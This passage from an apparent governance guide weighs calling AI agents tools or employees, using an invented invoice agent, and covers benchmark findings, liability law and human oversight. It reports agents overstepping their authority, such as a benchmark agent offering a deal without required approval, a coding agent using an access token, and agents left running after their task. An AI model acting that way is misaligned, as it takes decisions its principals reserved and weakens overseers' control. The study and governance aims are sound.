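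A personal name also gives staff someone to blame. If the wholesaler's staff explain a duplicate payment by saying that "Kevin" made a mistake, they may stop there, and nobody finds out why the check for duplicates failed. This could happen even if the shift of accountability towards the AI, one of the experiment's less certain results, turns out not to hold.

The label may also unsettle people. Managers whose leaders described AI as people were 13% more likely to feel unsure of their professional identity, according to BCG. This finding comes from the survey, so the label may not be the cause. Managers whose leaders present AI as a tool tend to want to adopt it, without the same rise in worries about job security. In the experiment's tool group, 58% of managers without agents on their firm's org chart said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable seeing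 an agent on the chart.

Putting agents on an organization chart would understandably worry people, since each box normally stands for someone's job. BNY's chief executive says that AI will not affect headcount, and the bank still hires thousands of people a year. But its head of talent is developing a process to decide whether a piece of work needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee, which makes the agent an explicit alternative to hiring someone. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told MIT Technology Review that marketing agents as replacements for humans is "a losing proposition" and that agents should improve what people can do.

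Calling an agent a tool won't reassure staff whom the firm intends to replace. *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) reports that Kathy Gersch, who runs the consultancy Kotter, asks staff whether a change is happening "to them, with them, or by them". If the wholesaler plans to cut its accounts staff from six to two, the four who will leave have little reason to care whether the policy calls the agent a tool.

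Ferrazzi and Smith, who advise companies on teamwork, draw a different lesson from the experiment. They want firms to keep calling agents teammates and to take the idea more seriously, with clear standards, a habit of challenging the agent's work and a human who owns the result. This could work in a firm that does all of those things, but the protection would then come from the standards and the owner, and the firm would still have to explain what the word "teammate" adds.

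### What speaks against calling an agent a tool

Calling an agent a "tool" suggests that a person is using it. Wiles illustrates the benefit of tool framing to HCAMag with the example of a person who asks ChatGPT to draft an email and reads it before sending, because "it has my name at the bottom". That person chose to use the software, gave it the task and knows what the result should look like.

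The wholesaler's clerk does none of this. Invoices arrive overnight, and the agent chooses a purchase order for each one, then decides whether to flag any price difference and what to include in the summary. The clerk sees only the draft. If company policy says that clerks "use a tool to process invoices", a finance director could reasonably believe that the clerks make those choices. That description is partly false, and it will become more so if agents gain authority as quickly as executives expect.

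This also limits the experiment's evidence for tool framing. The tool group read that they had used the AI tool themselves, so any benefit of that description might not extend to an agent that nobody prompts.

A second danger is that a firm will treat an agent like other software it buys, testing it once and leaving it running. This works for a program that does the same thing every time, but an agent can go wrong on cases the test didn't include, or get worse as the invoices change. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) therefore argues against treating agents as "turnkey software" (software ready to run on delivery) and recommends giving each agent its own digital identity and permissions limited to its task. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* goes further, warning that treating an agent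 like a tool invites "security risks and confusion". Workday sells software for managing staff and agents, so it has an interest in comparing the two.

None of these sources shows that firms calling agents "tools" have weaker controls than firms calling them "employees". A careful IT department limits access for all software, and BNY says it does the same for its digital employees. The danger is probably greatest in small firms without such a department. There, a finance manager might connect a new agent using their own login, as they would with any other app. The agent could then do everything the manager can, and the system's records would attribute its actions to the manager.

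Finally, people tend to blame the user when a tool goes wrong, so calling the agent a tool makes it easier to treat every faulty draft as user error. The clerk who approves 400 drafts a day and misses a faulty one has made a mistake. But if the agent compares only the first word of each supplier's name, it will keep producing similar faulty drafts until someone changes that rule, however carefully the clerk reads.

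### What designers and developers say about tools and teammates

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) shows how people who build AI systems use these words. The study is based on interviews of about an hour with 33 designers, researchers and engineers at three large technology companies. The interviews were about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind most agents, and 15 of the participants took part in a follow-up. The study used grounded theory, which draws its categories from what participants say instead of from a hypothesis set in advance. The interviewers did not bring up the words "tool" or "teammate" in the first interviews.

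The participants were usually comfortable with an LLM they could describe as a tool. With a tool, people made the decisions, the workflow had explicit review points, and everyone knew who owned the result. Participants became hesitant when the system seemed more like a teammate. One said that once it feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams delayed or dropped systems that worked well technically because they couldn't settle who would be responsible.

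They also described good uses of an AI teammate, mainly in brainstorming and early design, where the output is provisional and a person makes the final judgment. A software engineer compared it to brainstorming with another engineer. This suggests that the choice of word matters less when a person has to rework the output before it takes effect. Invoice approval is different because the draft can become a payment with one click.

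The study also supports the worry about user error. When the agent was framed as a tool, participants saw errors as a limitation of the tool or as misuse, but responsibility for errors was ambiguous when it was framed as a teammate. Neither framing is ideal for a firm that wants to find out what went wrong.

The participants' accounts suggest that good oversight often leads teams to see a system as a tool, rather than the label leading to good oversight. Teams narrowed what a system could do, added review steps and made a person visibly responsible, and after that they were willing to see it as a tool. One engineer said, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." A company that changes only the word in its policy leaves out the changes that improved oversight.

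These accounts come from people who design systems at large technology companies, not from clerks who check an agent's output all day. Vishwarupe and colleagues didn't measure errors or compare systems that teams called tools with those they called teammates.

### How agents fail in a coworker's role

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents can do what the word "coworker" implies. It puts an agent in a job at a simulated company for one working day. The agent has email, chat, a calendar and files, and its colleagues are other AI models with their own roles, authority and goals. The benchmark has 100 tasks across 60 occupations, with 482 simulated coworkers and 566 checks of things the agent must or must not do. It reports results for eleven leading models, most tested at two levels of reasoning effort, with three runs of each task.

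The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, completed 84.0% of tasks in at least one of the three runs but only 50.0% in all three, so success in one run was weak evidence of success in the next.

The agents were good at the technical side of the work and worse at knowing the limits of their role. On average they passed:

- 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, such as getting figures and schedules right
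- 69.7% of the checks whose difficulty came from other people in the organisation, such as knowing whose approval to get
- 61.3% of the checks within that organisational group that concerned discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule. It needs the sales manager's written approval before offering the advertiser a replacement slot. Astra 6.2 rebuilt the schedule and told the right people, but in two of the three runs it offered the slot without that approval. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

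The agent broke a rule that was in a contract in its own files. This is a problem for Fuller's plan if a firm relies on the job description alone. If the wholesaler's agent could email suppliers, it might promise one of them payment by Friday before anyone in finance had agreed, even if its written scope forbade this. Removing its ability to send the email would be more reliable. More reasoning effort doesn't solve the problem, because it cut failures to take required actions by 30% but failures to avoid forbidden ones by only 10%.

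A second AI model may also miss such mistakes. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the specific checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Every time a model reviewed one of the two bad days at the television station, it approved of the agent's work.

People are not obviously better at discretion. The researchers gave professionals the same jobs, most of them with an AI assistant. The professionals scored about the same as the average agent on discretion and 26 percentage points lower on technical checks. The comparison favours the agents, because the professionals had to learn about an unfamiliar company on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. A human employee who has spent a year at the wholesaler would know which suppliers the finance director handles personally.

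The exact pass rates are not a forecast for ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four test models had failed, simulated the coworkers, and used an AI model to grade the results. They also didn't vary what the agent was called, so the benchmark can't settle whether policy should call it a tool or an employee. But it does show how calling it an employee could mislead people. They give a competent colleague some latitude because they expect someone who does good technical work to also know which decisions are theirs to make, and these agents often did good technical work without showing that judgment.

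### A category between tool and employee

Since both "tool" and "employee" mislead, a firm might prefer a third term. Wiles and colleagues argue that managers already think of agents as a third category, because those with agents on the org chart treated "AI employees" neither like tools nor like human workers. In BCG's (2025) announcement of the MIT Sloan Management Review report, one of the report's authors likewise described agentic AI as neither a tool nor a teammate.

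The evidence that reviewers have a category between tool and employee comes from the same small subgroup as the experiment's other main results. It also points to a problem more than a solution. People know roughly how to check a spreadsheet and how to supervise a junior clerk, but they have no settled habits for something in between, and in the experiment the result was less checking.

Ferrazzi and Smith offer a more detailed scheme, with five ways in which people think of an agent. Each has its own risk:

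- **Tool:** fine for narrow tasks, but insufficient as the agent gains autonomy.
- **Intern:** people may waste time checking work it already does reliably.
- **Service provider:** people may hand over a result and lose sight of how the agent reaches it.
- **Teammate:** people may assume that it knows the organisation or shares responsibility.
- **Expert:** people may not question it.

They add that the same agent can fit several of these relationships, depending on the task. The wholesaler's agent might be a service provider for a regular supplier's monthly invoice and an intern for a new supplier's first one. This is a sensible way for a manager to think about how much freedom to give the agent, but a poor basis for company policy, because a clerk with 400 drafts to approve can't stop to ask which of the five relationships applies to each one.

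A simpler policy states what the agent may do for each type of task and uses a plain term such as "AI agent" throughout. The experiment gives some reason to decide what to call an agent separately from what it may do. The "AI employee" label did not significantly change how much decision-making authority managers thought AI should have, so a firm shouldn't expect the word "tool" to limit an agent's authority. No study has tested whether reviewers check more carefully when policy uses a neutral term.

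### Which management practices carry over

Firms can apply to agents the management routines that give them information or control, and leave out those that rely on an employee's conscience, memory or fear of consequences. The table applies this to the invoice agent.

| Practice with staff | Does it carry over? | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Yes, but without "other duties as required" | The agent matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approvals. It holds any invoice that has no purchase order. |
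| Least access | Yes | It has its own login. It can read invoices and purchase orders but cannot change a supplier's bank details or email suppliers. |
| Trial period | Yes, and again after any change to the model, instructions or access | It first processes old invoices with known errors, several times each. Then it drafts approvals for live invoices that clerks still process in full. |
| Regular evaluation | Yes | Every quarter, the firm measures the share of faulty drafts and removes access the agent no longer needs. |
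| Leaving procedure | Yes | The firm closes the agent's login and gives its open invoices to a person. |
| Blame and discipline | No, because the agent has nothing to lose | Staff find out which instruction, data or check let the error through, and fix it. |
| Trust earned by tenure | No, because an update can change how the agent behaves | A year without trouble doesn't justify less checking. Recent results for the same version and type of invoice might. |
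| Delegated sign-off | No, because the agent cannot answer for a payment | A person in finance approves every payment. |

An agent's trial needs more repetition than a new clerk's. An agent that correctly handles a certain kind of unusual invoice two times out of three will probably pass a single test. If each attempt is independent, it has about a 30% chance of passing three tests in a row and less than a 2% chance of passing ten. Running the same invoice ten times is easy with software, though nobody would ask a new clerk to do it.

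The quarterly interval comes from i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, which recommends reviewing an agent's performance, permissions and training data that often because what works at launch may drift. This is a reasonable starting point for routine invoices, but a change to a supplier's invoice layout or an update to the underlying model is a good reason to check sooner.

### Sample wording for the invoice agent

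The wholesaler could put the following in its policy:

1. **Description.** The invoice agent is AI software that the accounts team uses to process supplier invoices. For each invoice, it chooses a matching purchase order, decides whether to flag a discrepancy and drafts an approval, without step-by-step instructions from a person. It cannot release a payment until a person in the finance department approves it.
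2. **Name.** Staff call it "the invoice agent". It has no personal name, photograph or avatar. Every draft carries the line "Drafted by AI software. The approver must check it before payment."
3. **Job title.** The agent has no job title or grade. A written scope lists its tasks, its access and the cases it must pass to a person.
4. **Charts.** The organisation chart shows only people. A separate register lists the agent, its named owner, the systems it can enter and the date of its last evaluation. Any workflow chart that includes the agent marks it as "AI software" and shows the owner's name beside it.
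5. **Errors.** An error report states what was wrong with the draft, who approved it, and which instruction, data, access setting or check let the error through. "The agent did it" and "user error" are not sufficient explanations.
6. **Changes of wording.** A new name or description for the agent does not change the checks on its work.

The first clause calls the agent a tool but also states plainly what it decides, which addresses the strongest objection to the word "tool". The second keeps the useful part of Fuller's advice on names. Staff need a clear way to refer to the agent, and "the invoice agent" describes its job better than "Kevin" does.

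Some firms will want to keep agents on the organisation chart, or already have dozens there. In an interview for Freshworks' *To best manage AI, bone up on “policy fluency”*, Julia Bersin, a researcher at the Josh Bersin Company, advises them to label each agent clearly as AI and show who manages it. Labelling agents is quicker than redrawing the chart, and nobody has tested whether taking agents off it makes reviewers more careful. Such a firm could replace the fourth clause with "Each agent on the organisation chart carries the label 'AI software' and the name of its owner."

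The clause on errors will probably take the most practice, because it is tempting to blame the software ("Kevin mixed up two suppliers") or the user ("the clerk failed to check the supplier"). After a payment to the wrong supplier, a useful entry would read: "The draft matched the invoice to the wrong supplier's record. A clerk approved it on 3 March. The agent had compared only the first word of the supplier's name. IT has changed the rule so that it also compares tax numbers, and the accounts team is checking last month's payments for the same error."

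## What the law holds a firm to, whatever it calls its agents

Calling an AI agent an employee does not make the agent liable. Someone who suffers a loss still sues the firm that used the agent, or the company that developed it. If courts took the word "employee" literally, many firms would be worse off, because an employer usually pays for its employees' mistakes even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. The law is less settled on what the injured person has to prove.

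### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. Staff later told Moffatt this was wrong, and Moffatt claimed the price difference of 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

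In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the correct rule, as Business Law Today reports. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot (quoted in Sookman, 2024).

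In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. According to the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss, so the airline was not automatically liable. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers could not be expected to check one part of a website against another.

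Treating the chatbot as staff would not have helped the airline, because a company is also normally responsible for what its ticket clerks tell customers.

The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal's rulings do not bind courts, and the airline apparently presented no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. A better-prepared company might defeat a claim of negligence by showing that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, but it would still have to defend the chatbot's answers as its own.

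### California's AB 316

California put a similar rule into statute with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy and does not depend on what a firm calls them.

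The statute leaves other defences open, and the state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer, according to California Legislature's *AB 316*. If the wholesaler's agent helped to send money to the wrong account, the firm could still argue that:

- the loss would have happened anyway
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of loss
- someone else, such as the software's developer, was partly or wholly at fault.

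AB 316 also creates no new right to compensation. California already required people to take ordinary care, and a claimant who relies on that duty must still prove that the defendant breached it.

A firm may not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. These arguments can be nearly the same, so courts will have to decide where the banned one ends. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable, rather than the exact event, which weakens the second argument. For example, anyone who lets software prepare payments can foresee that some money may go to the wrong place.

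### A payment to a fraudster

Suppose a supplier delivers $50,000 of goods to the wholesaler. A fraudster intercepts the invoice and resends it with a different bank account number. The agent matches it to the purchase order, copies the new number into its draft and wrongly states that the bank details match the supplier's record. The clerk relies on this and approves the payment. The fraudster disappears with the money, and the wholesaler refuses to pay twice.

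The supplier could bring several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Against | What the supplier must prove | Does a careful defendant still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The wholesaler | It delivered the goods and has not received the price | Usually yes |
| Vicarious liability for the clerk | The wholesaler | The clerk is an employee and carelessly caused the loss while doing the job | Yes, if the clerk was careless |
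| The same rule, applied to the agent by analogy | The wholesaler | The agent, while doing its assigned work, caused the loss by doing something that would be careless in a person | Yes, if a court accepts the analogy |
| Negligence | The wholesaler or the developer | The defendant owed the supplier a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it | No |
| Product liability | The developer | The agent is a product that the developer sold with a defect, and the defect caused the damage | Sometimes, depending on the type of defect |

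The contract claim is the simplest. Paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Some American courts ask which side was better placed to prevent the fraud, which could weaken the supplier's claim if the fraudster got in through the supplier's mailbox. The other claims matter if the contract claim fails, or if the person who lost money had no contract with the wholesaler.

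Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The clerk is an employee, so the supplier would first try to show that the clerk was careless. But the clerk may have had good reason to trust a draft that said the bank details matched, and then the only obvious mistake is the agent's. A human assistant who wrote "bank details match" without checking would have been careless, and the wholesaler would have to pay however well it had trained that assistant. The supplier would ask the court to treat the agent the same way.

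An American court would probably treat an AI agent much like a tool, even if the firm's organisation chart shows it as a colleague. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, which does not recognise a computer program as a legal agent and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Restatement limits this position to the present, and some scholars disagree with it.

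The analogy could also work against injured people. Under agency law, a firm's liability for someone who acts on its behalf depends partly on how much it controls that person. Kolt warns that if this rule applied to AI agents, a firm could avoid liability by leaving its agent uncontrolled. PocketOS, for example, could have argued that its coding agent had no authority to use the access token.

To win a negligence claim, the supplier has to show that the wholesaler itself was careless, for example by never testing the agent on invoices with changed bank details. Agency law similarly makes a firm liable if it is negligent in selecting, training or supervising the people who act for it. Kolt thinks lawmakers could create a comparable rule for AI agents.

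American courts sometimes assess carelessness with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that phoning a supplier on a number already on file costs $10 in staff time, and that one in 1,000 invoices with a new bank account is fraudulent. For a $50,000 invoice, the expected loss is $50, so the wholesaler should make the call. For a $500 invoice, the expected loss is only 50 cents.

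The supplier must also prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. A claim based on the lack of a second review would fail if a second reviewer at the wholesaler would have caught only 41% of errors, as the tool group did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, because the fraud would probably have succeeded anyway. A claim based on the failure to phone the real supplier would be much stronger, because a call would almost certainly have exposed the fraud.

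Some courts allow partial compensation for a lost chance of avoiding harm. With a 41% chance of catching the fraud, the supplier would get 41% of $50,000, or $20,500. But Herbosch notes that courts mainly use this approach in medical malpractice cases.

Another obstacle is that negligence law sometimes limits compensation for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Moffatt could recover such a loss after relying on the airline's statement, but the supplier did not rely on anything the wholesaler told it. Herbosch adds that firms that deploy AI have no general duty of care covering every situation.

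A **product liability** claim is against the developer. It is a poor fit for the supplier because American product liability law consistently excludes purely economic loss. If a manufacturing fault makes a product depart from its intended design, the maker is liable even without carelessness. But courts are likely to treat most faulty AI output as a design problem, so the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

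The EU's new Product Liability Directive will not help the supplier either, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and does not cover money a company loses to a fraudster. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which ends a long argument about whether only physical goods count. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically difficult cases, presume that a product was defective or caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

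The directive could still matter to firms that build agents. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so it cannot assume that product liability always falls on someone else.

### An agent without intentions

A court judges carelessness by comparing someone's conduct with a reasonable person's, regardless of what they were thinking. An agent's lack of intentions is therefore not the main difficulty in the fraud case, though it matters more for wrongs that require intention or knowledge.

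Suppose the wholesaler allows its agent to email suppliers. A supplier asks about a late payment, and the agent falsely replies that the money went out yesterday. A person who wrote this knowing it was false could be liable for deceit. If software cannot know anything in the legal sense, a firm might escape liability by leaving such replies to an agent.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require the people who design, maintain and use it to act reasonably. To protect people's freedom, the law often demands proof of intention, but a program has no such freedom to protect. Without that requirement, for example, someone who fears being sued for an honest mistake may stop speaking in public.

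Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. If the wholesaler's agent agrees to a higher price, the wholesaler should not be able to get out of the deal by saying that nobody knew about it. Contract law already partly reflects this view. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the agents' actions.

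Their proposal does not settle whether the wholesaler must pay in the fraud case. If a court judges the agent's conduct as it would judge a person's, the false statement about the bank details was careless and the wholesaler pays. If the court judges how carefully the wholesaler chose and supervised the agent, the wholesaler may pay nothing if it tested the agent well. The essay supports both approaches in different places. The first fits better with the principle that replacing a person with software should not reduce a firm's duties, because an employer would have to pay for a human assistant's carelessness.

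Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They argue that this would achieve the practical aims of legal personhood without giving AI systems that status.

### Whether agents need new liability rules

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that negligence and product liability can handle harms from today's agents with some adjustments. Developers are usually best placed to prevent harm, he argues, because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards. He proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that a developer would be liable even without carelessness. Users should bear more responsibility the better they understand the risks. For example, a doctor who knows a diagnostic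 tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the blame with the developer.

By that standard, the wholesaler has a lot of responsibility, because it knows that about 2% of its agent's drafts contain an error, and invoice matching is much easier to understand than a self-driving car. Herbosch opposes strict liability for deploying firms, but thinks that the duty of a well-informed firm with a simple system should come close to it. Records from testing an agent therefore help to show that the firm took care, but they also show what it knew. Not testing is hardly safer, since a firm that doesn't monitor its agent may struggle to prove that it was careful.

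Herbosch's case is weakest on proof. He accepts that victims may find it hard to show whether carelessness caused a loss or a good system made a mistake. The EU considered a rule that courts would presume the causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but did not adopt it.

Kolt is less confident in existing tools. He finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that has information its user lacks or has too much discretion. But the usual remedies, such as bonuses, fines and close supervision, assume a human agent. He suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the fraud case, the developer could have improved how the agent compares account numbers, and the wholesaler could have required a phone call, so both might pay part of the loss.

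Some proposals would give AI systems legal personhood, so that people could sue them directly. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI system with personhood alone would have no representative and no assets to pay a claim.

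Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines and finds that all fail when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer. Her solution, which borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and drones, includes registration, proof that someone can pay for damage, and a way to suspend the agent. The wholesaler's agent does not raise this problem, because the supplier knows whom to sue.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Harvard Law School lecturer Jordi Weinstock classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to someone responsible. He compares Air Canada's chatbot to a Pomeranian because it has low potential for harm and an obvious owner. His example of a wolf is an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no clear owner. Weinstock thinks some kind of legal personhood may eventually be needed for agents like that.

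Access to money makes an agent more dangerous in this scheme, so the wholesaler's invoice agent would be less like a Pomeranian if it could release payments. Weinstock also compares "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task has ended, to stray dogs. A firm could create one by failing to disable an agent's login when the project's manager leaves. The agent would then be harder to control, but the firm would still be responsible for it. The dog comparison shows whom to sue more clearly than what a claimant has to prove.

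### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The claims above arise after someone suffers a loss. The EU AI Act requires some firms to supervise their AI before any loss occurs, and a firm that breaches these rules can be fined even if nobody sues. Article 26 requires a firm that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The firm must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

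This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it will apply from 2028.

Many business agents will never fall under Article 26. The stand-alone systems it covers are those used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, employee evaluation, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be covered, but matching a wholesaler's invoices to purchase orders is not on the list. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

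The firm's duties depend on how it uses the system, and that can change. If the wholesaler also had its agent score clerks on how many faulty drafts they missed, it would be using AI to evaluate employees and might take on duties beyond those in Article 26. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a firm which repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use assumes the obligations of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name.

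The overseer of a covered system needs both competence and authority. A clerk with no power to stop the agent would not qualify, nor would a systems administrator who does not understand the work.

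## Choosing a named owner and giving that person enough authority

Besides recording an owner's name in a register, a firm has to give that person authority over the agent, including the power to stop it, and enough time to use that authority. The owner also has to understand the agent's work. No trial has tested whether naming an owner reduces errors, and a firm that names one without granting authority may only be deciding in advance whom to blame.

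### Finding every agent

A firm can't assign owners to agents it doesn't know about. TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that few organisations can say with confidence how many agents they are running. It gives no figure, but the claim is plausible. The IT department may build some agents, a sales manager may buy another with a company card, and a software supplier may add one to a product the firm already uses.

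Managers will report only the agents they remember, so the wholesaler should also check its login accounts and access tokens, its bills for AI services, and the settings of its accounting and email software. An agent that runs under an employee's login will not stand out in any of these, which is one reason to give every agent its own login. Bhatiya and Movasseghi, writing for the consultancy Capco, also recommend separate logins because they make an agent's actions easier to track and audit.

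The list of agents can leave out chatbots that only return text. For every other agent, it should first state what the agent can change, such as payments, customer records or other software. If an agent can change something important but has no owner, the firm should switch it off until it has one. Switching it off is also a quick way to find out who depends on it.

### Who should own the invoice agent

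Treescape Technologies' *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026) describes an agent that refunds a customer even though the refund period has ended and the customer never returned the item. The person who set up the agent, the team that gave it access to payments, or the manager who agreed to use it might have to answer for this. The article recommends a named business owner who understands the process and has the authority to approve the agent's purpose, limits and acceptable risks.

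At the wholesaler, that person is the finance manager. She runs the invoice process every day and can tell whether a rise in refused drafts comes from a new supplier or a fault in the agent. The finance director has more authority but would hear about problems weeks later. The systems administrator could switch the agent off but could not say which invoices it should be allowed to handle. The clerks know the drafts best, but they have no say over the agent's settings or their own workload.

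The owner should be one person because members of a team can each assume that someone else is watching. Other people still do much of the work, which many firms divide using a RACI chart. The chart lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. Deloitte's *Decision making with AI* describes this as a possible first step, but argues that such charts assume authority is fixed, while decisions made with AI need override rights and escalation paths. For example, a chart might correctly list the finance manager as accountable for the invoice agent but not show who may switch it off when she is on holiday.

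The owner should not also be the reviewer. She chose what the agent may do and probably wants it to succeed, so if she approved its drafts she would be checking the results of her own decision. At the wholesaler this separation is incomplete, because the clerks who review the drafts report to her, and a clerk who rejects many drafts makes her project look bad. The clerks therefore need a way to take disagreements to the finance director, and someone outside the finance manager's team should measure how many errors get through.

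A very small company can't separate the roles this way. If the founder both owns the agent and approves its work, an outside accountant could check a sample of that work every month.

### The power to stop, narrow and refuse

**Stopping the agent.** The finance manager needs to be able to disable the agent's login herself, without waiting for IT. She won't always be at her desk, so any clerk and anyone on call in IT should be able to pause the agent too. Only she or her deputy should be able to restart it. A needless pause creates some manual work, but that usually does less harm than letting a fault run until the right person is available.

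An agent's owner should be able to restrict what it does as well as stop it completely. For example, she should be able to make an invoice agent hold invoices from new suppliers while it continues with the rest. If the agent handles 400 invoices a day and a clerk needs five minutes to process each one by hand, stopping it completely adds about 33 hours of work a day. An owner who can only stop the agent or leave it running will often leave it running.

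**Refusing a release.** The agent should not start work, be updated or gain new access until the owner agrees. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (2025) warns that firms with a successful, narrow agent tend to give it more autonomy, and that these upgrades may not trigger a full review. The finance director may overrule the finance manager's refusal, but should do so in writing and answer for that release.

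Formally having these powers does not make them easy to use. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose a mathematical model in which people treat an algorithm's recommendation as a default and are reluctant to depart from it. One of their examples is a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. The finance manager has a similar reason to hesitate if the finance director asks about every stop and never asks why the agent is still running. The wholesaler can reverse this by letting her stop the agent without first giving a reason and requiring a written reason to restart it. The wholesaler also shouldn't judge her mainly by how many invoices the agent processes.

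A firm can check whether anyone is using these powers. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests choosing three workflows in which AI shapes important decisions and counting the documented cases of a person going against its recommendation over six months. The wholesaler's agent produces about 1,000 faulty drafts in six months. If clerks catch 41% of them, as the tool group did in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the log should contain about 400 refusals. If it contains only three, clerks are approving almost everything or not recording their refusals.

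The owner will rarely have reason to stop the agent, so the firm can learn less about her from a low number of stops than from a drill. Twice a year, the internal auditor can ask her to stop the agent and measure how long she takes. *The 'human exception' in AI governance* (Hardoon, 2026) criticises frameworks that test AI closely but assume that the human is a reliable last line of defence. Such frameworks would miss an owner who has forgotten how to disable the agent's login.

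### The record for the invoice agent

The finance manager in this invented firm is Helen Marsh. Her record for the agent fits on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, with its own login |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, finance manager |
| Deputy | Piotr Nowak, financial controller |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and draft approvals |
| Access | Can read invoices, purchase orders and supplier records. Can write drafts. Cannot release payments, change bank details or email suppliers. |
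| Cases it must hold | Invoices without a purchase order |
| Reviewers | The accounts clerks, who approve or refuse each draft |
| Disagreements | Clerks may go to the finance director |
| Who can pause it | Owner, deputy, any accounts clerk, IT on call |
| Who can restart it | Owner or deputy, with a written reason |
| Who can change it | IT makes changes after the owner approves them |
| What the owner reads | Refused drafts and error reports, every week |
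| Owner's time | Three hours a week |
| Next evaluation | 31 March, or sooner after a change to the model, instructions or access |
| Accepted | Signed by Helen Marsh and Piotr Nowak, 5 January |

The entry on what the owner reads is easy to leave out. If it is missing after an error, she can say that nobody told her about a fault, or her superiors can insist that she must have known.

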